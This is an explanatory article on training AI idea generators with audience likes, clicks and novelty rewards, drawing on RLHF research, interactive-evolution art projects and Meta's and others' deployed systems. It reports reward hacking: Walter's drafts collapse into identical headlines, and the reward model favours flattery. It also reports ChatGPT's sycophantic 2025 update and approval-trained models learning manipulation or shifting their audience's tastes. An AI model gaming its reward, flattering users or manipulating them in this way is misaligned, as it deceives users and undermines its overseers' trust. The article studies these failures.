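# Training AI idea generators on live audience approval and novelty

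## What is training on live audience approval?

Training on live audience approval means adjusting an AI model according to how real people react to its outputs, which might be jokes, posts, research plans or pictures. People see these outputs while using a website or app, and some respond with a like, a vote or a heart. Countable favourable reactions like these are called approval signals. Engagement is a broader term for all measured reactions, favourable or not, including clicks, shares, time spent and replies, even angry ones. Engineers convert the approval signals into a score and train the model to produce outputs that score higher.

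The fullest version of this method combines a live audience, open-ended ideas with no known right answer, a second reward for ideas that differ from earlier ones, and training that repeats for as long as the model keeps posting. Few systems have all four. Most of the evidence comes from systems with only some of these parts, from experiments in which other models stand in for the audience, and from theory.

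### The loop

Suppose a model posts one idea a day for a neighbourhood event. On Monday it proposes a soup swap, and 20 of the 400 people who see the post tap like. On Tuesday it proposes a street quiz, and 60 of 400 viewers tap like. The reward, which is the number that training is meant to increase, can be likes per viewer: 0.05 for the soup swap and 0.15 for the quiz. Training slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make outputs like the quiz more likely and outputs like the soup swap less likely. The adjusted model then produces Wednesday's idea, and the audience's reaction to it is used for the next adjustment.

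Training on live audience approval is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for ChatGPT, in which the company gives the model a prompt, rates the responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Engineers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. The reward doesn't show why the quiz scored higher. It may have been a better idea, had a better first line, or gone out on a duller evening.

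One post a day is also too slow. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used 31,000 prompts in its reinforcement learning step. At one a day, that would take 85 years. So engineers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the audience's reaction and score the drafts. They typically fit it to pairs of outputs in which a person has marked the one they prefer. The standard formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the quiz scores one point above the soup swap, the model predicts that 73% of people would pick the quiz. If it scores three points above, the prediction is 95%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the whole process of collecting human judgments, fitting a reward model to them and training the policy to score well on it.

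The reward model needs a lot of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Large platforms have plenty of data. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) starts from 636 million engagement events by 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform, filters them to 435,000 samples, and trains a language model to predict how a given user would react to a given item. The trained model is a simulated audience, fitted to real people's behaviour, that can supply rewards without anyone seeing a post.

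### The KL penalty

With nothing to hold it back, training pushes the policy towards outputs unlike any that the reward model learned from, where its predictions are worth little. The usual restraint is the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians behind the measure), a cost for moving the trained model's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. In slightly simplified notation, the standard objective that Lambert gives is to find the policy π that maximizes

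E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is the prompt, such as "propose today's event", y is the output, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that output. E[ ] is the average over the policy's outputs. KL( π ‖ π₀ ) is zero when the policy π and the starting model π₀ give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. Engineers choose β, which sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π₀.

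Suppose the starting model would propose a quiz one time in a thousand, and the trained model proposes one one time in ten. The ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is 4.6. KL is the average of such logarithms over everything the trained model produces. With β at 0.1, a quiz that scores 3 counts in training as 3 − 0.46, or 2.54. A soup swap that scores 2.7 counts for more than the quiz if the model proposes it no more often than it did at the start.

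The penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, but the audience can still change. In a loop that runs for months, the reference model can change too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took its chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. The reference model was a running average that included the first version and intermediate ones.

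### Paid raters and live audiences

Much of RLHF was developed with paid raters. Lambert describes how the buyer and a data vendor agree on long written instructions that spell out corner cases and priorities. Raters usually see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Every item gets a judgment because the buyer pays for one. A contract of about $500,000 might bring weekly batches of data for six weeks.

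People in a live audience don't have to react. Of the 400 people who saw the quiz, 340 did nothing, and we can't tell from the count whether they disliked it or were busy. Those who do react do so selectively. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's characters often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and gave it to the final concrete answer, or gave it at the end of a chat, among the thank-yous and good-nights. Models that predicted thumbs-ups therefore favoured flattery, and long answers over useful questions.

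The audience doesn't follow rating guidelines. One person may like a post because the idea is clever, and another because the picture has a dog in it. Nie and colleagues considered user reactions noisy even after heavy filtering and used trained annotators' preferences as their main reward, though a separate Meta project trained a model on heart reactions. The platform also distorts the counts, because people can like only what it shows them. The same post gets a different number of likes at the top of the feed than lower down, so the reward measures both the idea and its placement.

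Audience taste also changes over time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that standard training methods assume fixed preferences, but people's preferences change, and the system itself may be one cause. Reward models can become less accurate even when preferences stay the same. One that Nie and colleagues trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred response 72.5% of the time on that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the next three batches, where guessing would give 50%. The annotators' guidelines hardly changed, so the drop probably reflects new conversations and new model versions more than new tastes. Changes in a live audience's taste would add to this problem.

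### Why ideas depend on approval

Despite these faults, developers use approval to train idea generators because ideas have no answer key. A program that can check the answer to a maths problem can't check whether a street quiz is a good idea.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) directly compares models trained with a rule-based answer-checker and models trained with a reward model for human preference, using prompts that ranged from competition maths to open conversation. With the checker, open-ended quality stayed low whatever the prompts. With the reward model, the score on a common chat benchmark rose from 34.3 when all the prompts were maths to 61.2 when all were chat. The models trained with the reward model also nearly matched those trained with the checker on maths and code. However, a language model judges the chat benchmark, and Lambert warns in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad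 Reputation* that gains on such tests don't carry over in proportion to real use.

A model can also be trained without an answer key by rewarding it for sharing phrases with a reference text. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) objects that phrase-matching misses the content people care about and gives a noisy reward. Phrase-matching works especially badly for new ideas, because nobody has written down the best ones yet.

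### Goodhart's law

Approval is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People often restate his observation as a warning that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Reward hacking is the machine-learning version of this problem, in which training raises the reward in a way that doesn't serve the goal behind it. For example, a model could learn to win approval by ending every post with a compliment to the reader.

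Gao and colleagues measured the effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, because asking people at every step would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels and optimized against those. The simplest method was to draw n drafts and keep the one that the small model scored highest. True quality, as scored by the gold model, followed the formula d × (a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model.

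This example uses a = 1 and b = 0.25, invented values that give round numbers. It also assumes that the proxy score rises by one point per unit of distance, though the real curves bend.

| Drafts per post | Distance d | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

The proxy and the quality rose together up to 150 drafts. After that, the proxy climbed by another half while quality fell back to its level at six drafts, so anyone watching only the proxy would have seen steady progress. With reinforcement learning, quality also rose and then fell, though the curve followed a different formula. In this set-up, the KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve quality at any given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues thought the result might depend on their settings.

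Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the safe amount of optimization increases with the amount of data, but only slowly. The attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL distance allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward model, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles that logarithm, which doubles the useful KL distance and raises the attainable gain by about 40%. They proved bounds of this form in a simplified model and found that the law fitted experiments in which a large reward model was again the judge.

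Meta ran into the problem with real users. The reward model for user traffic scored version 12 of Meta's characters higher than the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. Nie and colleagues report that in a week-long test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9% and the share of people engaging barely changed. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

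Even a successful version 12 would have shown only that people used the product more. Training an idea generator this way relies on two proxies. The reward model predicts the audience's likes, and the likes serve as a measure of the ideas' worth. More data makes the reward model better at predicting likes, but it doesn't make likes a better measure of worth. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update whose training had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward. The users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. But it flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company blamed a combination of changes and said user feedback had likely amplified the shift towards this behaviour.

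### Novelty, manipulation and drift

Rewarding approval alone also encourages repetition, because once quizzes prove popular, the model can keep earning reward by proposing one every day. Training therefore also rewards novelty. An idea's novelty score is its distance from the model's stored earlier ideas. In their survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) treat creativity as requiring both novelty and value, since novel ideas can be arbitrary or incoherent and valuable ones can be redundant. The hope is that approval will supply the value. The researchers also find that training methods with a novelty or diversity reward often do well at storytelling but struggle in science, where an idea must also fit the facts.

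One worry about this kind of training is manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence, and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. For example, a post that wins support for a car-free street by citing local accident figures is rational persuasion, while one that invents an injured child is manipulation. The paper counts the attempt to manipulate as a harm in itself ("process harm"), even if nobody falls for it. "Outcome harm" occurs only if the attempt changes someone's beliefs or behaviour in a way that harms them.

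"Deliberately" is an awkward word for a trained model. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) list intent as a feature of manipulation alongside incentive, covertness and harm, and note that optimizing for approval or clicks can teach a model manipulation that no designer wanted. The incentive in this loop is enough to cause concern. If the invented child earns more hearts, training makes the model more likely to invent children, whether or not it intends to deceive.

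The other worry is drift, a change in the audience that the loop itself causes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates two forms. The membership of the audience can change, as when inflammatory posts attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. The same people can also come to like different things, which is an induced preference shift. For example, a street that gets quizzes for a year may come to want quizzes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats this second form as inherent, because people construct their preferences partly through interaction, so the system helps produce the signal it is trained on.

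Either form of drift can raise the reward without improving the ideas. Krueger and colleagues don't consider such shifts inherently bad, and they distinguish between a system having an incentive to cause them and acting on it. Even if changing the audience might increase the reward, training may never find a way to do it, because the effect is too hard to learn or because the method uses only the immediate reaction.

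## What happened when audiences bred music and pictures?

Before language models, several artists and scientists built generators that a live audience could steer over many rounds. The output was open-ended, but most of these systems had no policy to train. The computer kept a collection of tunes or pictures and bred new ones from those the audience liked.

Researchers call the method interactive evolution. *Evolving Line Drawings* traces several such systems for images to the biologist Richard Dawkins's insect-like "biomorphs". The user picked the most appealing biomorph on the screen, the computer made mutated copies of it, and the user picked again.

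With a larger audience, a round might start with a population of 100 tunes, each stored as a string of symbols that a program can turn into sound. Listeners rate the tunes, and each tune's average rating serves as its fitness, so nobody has to write down what makes a tune good. The computer removes the low-rated tunes (selection), builds each new tune from pieces of two surviving tunes' strings (recombination), and changes a few of the new tune's symbols at random (mutation). The new tunes then join the population for the next round.

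Biles and Eign point out in *GenJam Populi* that a computer can breed large populations for hundreds or thousands of generations if it can calculate fitness by itself. Breeding music with human judges is slower because a person has to hear each tune at the speed it plays. Biles and Eign call this limit the fitness bottleneck. The same problem leads engineers to train reward models.

### GenJam

John Biles of the Rochester Institute of Technology wrote GenJam, a program that improvises jazz solos over a synthesized rhythm section. At first, a single listener trained it by typing "g" for good or "b" for bad as it played. Each keystroke raised or lowered the fitness of the bar and phrase then playing, with a delay to allow for the listener's reaction time. At a one-day student technology fair, passers-by took turns at the keyboard and bred about 15 generations from a random start. The trained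 program played three pieces at the closing recital, which several of its trainers attended.

On November 12, 1994, Biles let a concert audience in Hartford, Connecticut do the training. Each person held up the green side of a card if they liked the music or the red side if they disliked it, and hid the card if they had no strong feeling. Biles looked at the amount of red and green in the room and typed the g's and b's himself. The audience trained a small population over three solos, and Biles then traded phrases with the trained population on a fourth tune.

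Biles and Eign call it "naive" to assume that more listeners would make feedback faster and more reliable. Everyone at the concert heard the same bars, so a bigger crowd could make the feedback on those bars more reliable but couldn't evaluate more music in the same time. Their main lesson was about confusion among listeners, most of whom didn't believe the rule was so simple and imagined a more complicated system behind it. People who misunderstand what their vote does may not vote for what they like. Biles and Eign don't report measuring whether the solos improved.

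Biles later removed explicit fitness from GenJam. When the program trades four-bar phrases with a human player, it makes each phrase as it plays it, so nobody can reject a bad one first. In *GenJam in Transition*, Biles (2002) relied instead on variation rules that nearly always give musical results. GenJam takes the phrase the human has just played and, for example, reverses it, turns it upside down or shifts its pitch. "If the human plays well, GenJam will too," he writes. Biles's rules and the human player now supplied the taste that had come from the audience. A model that posts ideas online, by contrast, has time to write many drafts and discard most of them before anyone sees one.

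### DarwinTunes

At Imperial College London, Bob MacCallum and Armand Leroi tried to ease the bottleneck by moving the listening online. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues ran their DarwinTunes program for 2,513 generations with 6,931 raters (*Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, 2012). Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) describes the rules. The program held 100 eight-second loops of artificial sound, each with four bars of four beats and the Western 12-tone scale. Visitors rated loops from one to five. Whenever 20 loops had ratings, the program paired the top ten at random to breed and dropped the bottom ten.

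The program made 50,480 loops and collected 85,533 ratings, an average of only about 1.7 per loop. If raters heard a loop once through for each rating, they listened for 190 hours in total.

The researchers later measured progress by having listeners rate loops from different generations side by side. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. Chord clarity and rhythmic complexity, which software could measure, levelled off around the same time.

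To find out why, MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price devised in the early 1970s. It splits any evolutionary change into two parts:

w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Here z is a trait, such as a loop's appeal, and w is the loop's number of offspring. A bar over a letter means the average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in average appeal from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when the more appealing loops have more offspring, so it measures selection. In the last term, Δz is how much a loop's offspring differ from it in appeal, and E( ) is also an average. This term measures how much appeal the population gains or loses in copying.

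Suppose there are two loops with appeal 2 and 4, which average 3. The first leaves no offspring and the second leaves two. Selection contributes +1. If the daughters are as good as their parent, average appeal rises to 4. If shuffling and mutation cost each daughter one point, copying contributes −1 and the average stays at 3, even though listeners chose as firmly as before. (DarwinTunes loops had two parents, but the accounting is the same.)

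A plateau could therefore mean that selection had weakened or that copying had begun to undo its effects. Baravalle and Luque (2022), in *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, describe how the researchers decided between these explanations. The researchers estimated how appeal depended on chords and rhythm together, and found that selection was probably as strong during the plateau as before. The loops had also not reached the most appealing combination, so copying was the likely cause. Good loops had come to depend on parts that worked together, and recombination kept splitting those parts up. Mutation may also have damaged these combinations.

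The makers liked the music but acknowledged its limits. By 500 to 600 generations the loops "were sounding really good", Leroi said in The World's *Musical Evolution Shaped by Consumers* (2013). He told Scientific American that they were like electronic dance music and that "you don't want to listen to them all night". MacCallum told Inside Science that "more pleasing is not the same as a Mahler symphony". In the same article, Sharon Levy, who teaches at the Juilliard School, objected that much of what people value in Western music is how a composer develops material over a long span, which an eight-second loop is too short for.

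Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, questioned how much selection shapes real culture. DarwinTunes changed its loops at random, so any improvement had to come from the listeners' choices. But people who pass on a song or a language change it in ways that suit human minds. In one line of experiments, people learned an artificial language from earlier learners' attempts, and over time the language acquired basic properties of real languages without any selection.

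Language models are closer to those learners than to DarwinTunes. Their drafts already resemble things people write, so the audience has less to build and the model's existing tendencies shape more of the result. The DarwinTunes plateau may not occur with language models, because training on approval adjusts the model rather than splicing two finished posts together.

### Electric Sheep and Picbreeder

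The artist Scott Draves's screensaver Electric Sheep used idle computers to jointly render abstract animations. In *Electric Sheep*, Draves describes each "sheep" as a loop of about four seconds whose fitness came from the collective votes of thousands of users. Users could also design sheep by hand and add them to the gene pool, so votes alone don't explain how good the sheep looked. In *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver*, Draves (2005) concluded from 11 weeks of data that the system mainly amplified its human collaborators' creativity.

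The Picbreeder website, which ran from 2008 until about 2016, let each user breed pictures alone. A small neural network generated each picture by computing the colour of every point from its coordinates, and mutations altered the network. A user started from any published picture or a random starting point, chose one or more parents from a set of mutated versions, and repeated this for as long as they liked. They then published the result for others to branch from. Users also rated pictures, but the ratings only helped decide which ones the home page displayed, alongside the newest, the most branched and a random selection.

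Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, studied the ancestry of 9,758 of the site's pictures. One user, BurnedDirt, kept to clean shapes and straight lines, while others favoured faces or insects. One line of descent ran from a face to an eye, then to a frog and then to a car. A rule that kept only the most car-like pictures would have thrown out the face. Earlier researchers had tried to evolve finished Picbreeder images again by selecting only for resemblance to them, and failed. Quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example in each of many niches, did better.

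### Picbreeder with models as the users

Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and simulated its users with vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. In each session a model, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw 100 pictures from the archive and either chose one to branch from or started afresh. It then selected parents from 15 pictures at a time over 20 generations and published one picture with a title. Fresh copies of the model rated the archive. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran every setting six times.

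Visual coverage and semantic coverage measure variety using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar items lie close together. Visual coverage is higher when the pictures' embeddings are more spread out, and semantic coverage is the same measure applied to one-sentence captions of the pictures. Tree balance is higher when users branch evenly from many pictures instead of repeatedly from a few.

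| Who made the choices | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| The model, standard settings | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| The model with 10 personalities | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| The model with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Picbreeder's human users | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

On standard settings, the model's archive was barely more varied than one produced by random choices. It held dozens of near-copies of the same fox-like and fishbone-like shapes. Replacing a quarter of the model's selections with random ones raised both kinds of coverage, but the model still branched from the same favourites. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, concentrated its selections on favourites even more.

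Memory helped only up to a point. Without a record of its previous step, the model published duplicates, and visual coverage fell to 0.527. With a record of ten steps, coverage was even lower, and several runs filled with pictures of soda cans seen from above.

The personalities were short descriptions written by another model, and each session began with one chosen at random. With ten personalities, the archive split into separate areas for different personalities. One, searching for the dry red of terracotta, produced a large set of nearly identical red swatches. With 1,000, semantic coverage slightly exceeded that of the human archive. But between 10% and 20% of the images were noisy, mostly grey patterns that depicted nothing, and the researchers still found the human archive more evocative. Noise can raise a coverage score as if it were variety, which is a problem for any novelty reward.

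All these runs used Picbreeder's branching rule, yet their archives ranged from repetitive to very varied. Letting individuals branch is therefore not enough to keep variety, because their preferences also have to differ.

### Botto

Botto, an automated artist that Mario Klingemann launched in 2021, comes closer to the full loop than the breeding systems because it has a live audience, retrains repeatedly and deliberately makes room for novelty. Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein (2022) describe its weekly cycle in *Botto*. A prompt generator combines random words and sentences, and image models turn the prompts into 4,000 pictures. A "taste model", a reward model fitted to past votes, picks 350 to show voters, who see two at a time and choose one. Their votes retrain the taste model and the prompt generator, and the week's winner goes to auction as an NFT, a tradable digital certificate.

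More than 90% of the pictures never reach a voter. If the taste model chose all 350 that do, it would learn only about the kinds of picture it already favoured. Botto therefore also shows pictures that look different from what the audience has seen. In *Botto DAO One Year Anniversary Event*, a community member's account, Papa (2022) quotes Klingemann as hoping this would keep Botto from becoming repetitive or "just trying to please". Setting places aside for unfamiliar work is one of several ways to combine approval with novelty, but Klingemann and colleagues don't compare Botto with and without those places, so their effect on its variety is unknown.

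Botto's voters hold its cryptocurrency, which gives them a stake in the result, and a larger holding can give a vote more weight. At first, the project used its auction income to buy back and destroy tokens, which was meant to make the remaining ones more valuable. Klingemann and colleagues say this gave voters an incentive to pick images that would sell for high prices. A vote could then be a guess about what collectors would pay, regardless of what the voter thought of the picture.

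Papa recounts a dispute over paying voters directly. Supporters said voters deserved a return because they took a financial risk by locking up their tokens. Opponents warned that money could spoil the pleasure of taking part and attract bots or people voting at random. From November 2022, half the auction income went directly to contributors.

By then Botto had sold 42 works for over 770 ether, about $2.5 million at the time of sale. The buyers partly overlapped with the voters. One regular bidder was CyborgDAO, a collectors' group that sold its first 123 access keys only to holders of Botto's tokens. Papa credits its bidding with raising the returns.

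### Does pooling votes make work bland?

When DarwinTunes came out, the Why Evolution Is True blog post *Can natural selection create the “perfect pop song”?* (2012) objected to the idea of composing by public vote. It preferred "the visionary" to "the compiler" and compared the result to composite pictures of celebrities' faces, which have beauty but no character.

Arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose everyone gives one tune 3.2 out of 5, while half the listeners give another tune 5 and the other half give it 1. The divisive tune averages 3 and loses. On a site like Picbreeder, anyone who liked it could breed new tunes from it, even if others hated it.

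DarwinTunes and Picbreeder differ in too many other ways to settle whether this account is right, although the pleasant, dance-like loops of the first and the odd creatures of the second seem to fit it. DarwinTunes did little averaging of scores. Each loop got only about 1.7 ratings, so one listener's approval was often enough for a divisive loop to survive. The blending came more from breeding, because a strange loop that survived had to mate with a random partner. Picbreeder users could breed from a single picture and keep its oddities.

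DarwinTunes also discarded loops and never held more than 100, whereas Picbreeder's published pictures stayed available, so someone who saw a use for an unpopular picture could still branch from it later. The materials differed too, since every loop had the same length, beat and scale. The audience may also have been narrow, as Leroi suspected that the dance-music style reflected the sort of people who visit such a website.

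Pooled ratings probably favour inoffensive work, but Picbreeder's variety also came partly from its lasting archive and its users' different tastes. A fair test would keep the generator, archive and audience the same and change only how the choices are combined.

It also matters whether voters can express dislike. GenJam's audience could show red to disapprove, and DarwinTunes listeners could answer "I can't stand it". A like button doesn't record dislike, so a street quiz that annoys half its viewers can earn as many likes as one that annoys nobody. Training on likes alone therefore penalizes divisive ideas less than training on average ratings does, but it also doesn't teach the model to avoid annoying people.

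## How do likes and clicks become a reward, and does training on them work?

Training on likes and clicks raises likes and clicks. Meta has shown this twice with real users, once with advertising text and once with a chatbot, although the chatbot became less helpful as it received more hearts from users. There is less evidence for open-ended ideas, because the closest attempt, a prototype that writes social media posts, has not been tested on a live audience. In all these systems, reactions are hard to turn into a reward because their number depends on much more than the text.

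### Why raw counts mislead

Ten likes are a good result for an account with 1,000 followers but a poor one for an account with 100,000. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, give a similar example in describing Walter, their prototype for writing posts on the social network Bluesky. They note that the count also depends on timing and placement, that a low count may just mean that few people care about the topic, and that a high one may come from controversy or from people gaming the numbers.

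Dubach, in *Social Media Success Prediction*, tested how well a model could predict success on Hacker News, where readers vote on links, mostly about technology, from titles alone. Among the 10% of posts the model scored highest, 62% reached 100 points, about 1.9 times the rate for posts picked at random. The wording clearly matters, but a model given only the title can't account for the hour of posting, the day's other news or who submitted the link.

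The simplest remedy is to subtract an account's usual score, which engineers call baseline normalization. Walter first combines the reactions to a post into one number:

engagement = 9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes

It then subtracts the average for the account's last five posts that contained links. Suppose a small account's post gets 2 reposts, 1 reply and 8 likes, which makes 30. If the account usually gets 12, the post scores +18. A large account's post gets 20 reposts, 15 replies and 60 likes, which makes 300, but that account usually gets 400, so the post scores −100. The small account's wording therefore earns the higher reward, even though the large account's post got ten times the engagement.

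Subtracting an account's average leaves some distortions. A large account's counts also swing by larger amounts, and if luck alone moves its posts 100 points up or down, those swings outweigh the small account's +18. An account with no history gets a baseline of zero, so its first post gets credit for its full count. The average can't correct for one post that went out during a football final. A reply adds four points whether it contains thanks or a complaint, so Walter's score measures engagement rather than approval.

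### Comparing texts that differ in nothing else

A cleaner method is to compare two texts that differ only in wording. Krishnan and Evans partly do this by choosing a news article and then collecting posts that different people wrote about it. This holds the topic constant, but the accounts and posting times still vary.

Facebook's advertisers had already produced better comparisons. They often submit several texts for one ad with the same image, title and target audience. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) turned records of these ads into about 7 million pairs of texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate in each pair as better. They used only texts with at least 2,000 views.

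They also tried a reward model that predicted each text's click-through rate directly. It was worse at ranking similar texts, and ranking matters more than the exact rate because training depends on distinguishing between drafts.

Even these pairs are noisy. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, chance alone would put them in the wrong order almost three times in ten after 2,000 views each. The two audiences may also differ, because Facebook's system tests the versions to find the one that does best. The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of the pairs it had not seen in training, compared with 50% for guessing.

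A signal that weak can still be useful when training uses a great many examples, because random errors tend to cancel out while a small, consistent preference adds up. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, and training can teach the model to exploit them.

Chat users normally see only one reply to each message, not a pair to compare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much this matters. They took a public set of paired judgments, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two responses than one trained on full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. But the labels still came from deliberate comparisons, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the other faults of live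 reactions.

### Walter

Each published post produces only one result, and an account can't post eight versions of the same thing to see which does best. Walter therefore has to score drafts without publishing them. Krishnan and Evans's solution is to reward a draft for resembling posts that did well. An embedding model turns every text into 384 numbers, and the reward for a draft y is:

R(y) = max over past posts y′ of [ sim(y, y′) × w(y′) ]

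The similarity, sim(y, y′), is 1 when two texts have the same embedding and near 0 when they have nothing in common. The weight w(y′) is the past post's success score, rescaled so that the best post gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The "max" means that only the best match counts.

Suppose an old post about a street quiz has a weight of 1 and one about a soup swap has a weight of 0.4. A draft with a similarity of 0.6 to the quiz post and 0.9 to the soup post gets the larger of 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so its reward is 0.60. A draft closer to the quiz post would get more, and a word-for-word copy would get the maximum of 1. The formula therefore works against novelty, because an idea unlike anything people have posted scores badly even if readers would have loved it. One very popular post also stretches the scale and leaves most ordinary posts with weights near zero.

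Krishnan and Evans trained a small language model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It wrote eight drafts at a time, and training compared each draft's reward r with those of the group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

A positive A makes a draft more likely in future, and a negative A makes it less likely.

In an early run, the drafts were varied for about 80 steps, then grew more alike. After step 100, all eight were identical, each consisting of the article's headline followed by its link. Krishnan and Evans describe this as a form of reward hacking. The designers explain the shift to headlines as a way of avoiding penalties, since a bare headline broke none of their rules. The model then kept producing the same draft because identical drafts earn identical rewards, which makes A zero for all of them and leaves the model with no signal to learn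 from.

Each fix Krishnan and Evans tried caused a new problem. After they penalized drafts for being too similar to each other, the model produced posts that repeated the same phrase several times. As the penalties accumulated, it began to output its own instructions instead of a post. By then the penalties for one draft could total 2.8 points, while good posts typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8. Krishnan and Evans cut the maximum total penalty to 0.85. They recommend that penalties total no more than half the typical positive reward, but their new maximum still exceeds that limit.

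Krishnan and Evans also added short phases of training on the articles whose drafts varied most in score, to try to reduce stock phrasing. Their example is a story about the American company DoorDash buying its British rival Deliveroo. After this training, the post gained a joke about 3.9 billion cookies but wrongly described Deliveroo as making an offer to DoorDash. They present the new post as an improvement. Their reward doesn't include a fact check, so it couldn't have detected the error.

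On six test prompts, the trained model's posts scored 4.7 out of 5 for "engagement quality", against 3.1 for the original model. Krishnan and Evans call these results preliminary and qualitative. They plan to test posts on a live audience but report no such test, so it is still unknown whether Walter's posts would get more likes than anyone else's.

### AdLlama

Jiang and colleagues did run a live test. Their model, AdLlama, powers a Meta tool that takes an advertiser's text and suggests variations, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. It started from a version of Meta's Llama 2 language model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to imitate a set of selected ads. Training then maximized the following objective:

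E[ r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) − α · length(y) ]

The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty of standard RLHF. Jiang and colleagues added the third, a penalty for each word or piece of a word, because the model had tended to write overly long texts.

The reward model's score rose reliably during training, but after a certain number of steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. To avoid this, the researchers chose an earlier version of the ad-writing model, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgments.

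The trial ran for 10 weeks, from February to April 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Based on the standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is roughly 0.7% to 13%, so it is more certain that AdLlama raised the rate than by how much. Without adjusting for each advertiser's history, the rates were 3.04% with the imitation model and 3.44% with AdLlama, a rise of 13%.

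Better wording may explain only part of the increase in click-through rate. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, though they didn't create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. More variations also give Facebook's delivery system more texts to choose from, which could raise the click-through rate even if the average text were no better. The trial therefore measures the effect of giving advertisers the tool, including how they used it.

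Clicks are a proxy here too. Advertisers usually want sales, but Jiang and colleagues found purchases too noisy to train on because they are so rare. A text that attracts clicks from curious people who buy nothing would therefore earn a high reward.

The trial measured clicks, views, and the numbers of ads and variations, but not accuracy, so the results can't show whether the extra clicks came from clearer descriptions or from exaggerated ones. An advertiser has to approve each text before it runs, which gives some protection against false claims about the product. A model that posts its own ideas has no such reviewer unless its designers add one.

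### Training a chatbot on hearts

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes how Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, trained a reward model on signs of engagement, such as whether the user kept the conversation going. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message and sent the one the reward model scored highest. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations grew up to 70% longer, and retention, the share of users who came back, rose by more than 30%. This method chose among the chatbot's replies without training the chatbot itself. It also rewarded engagement rather than approval, and a conversation can run long because the user still hasn't got what they wanted.

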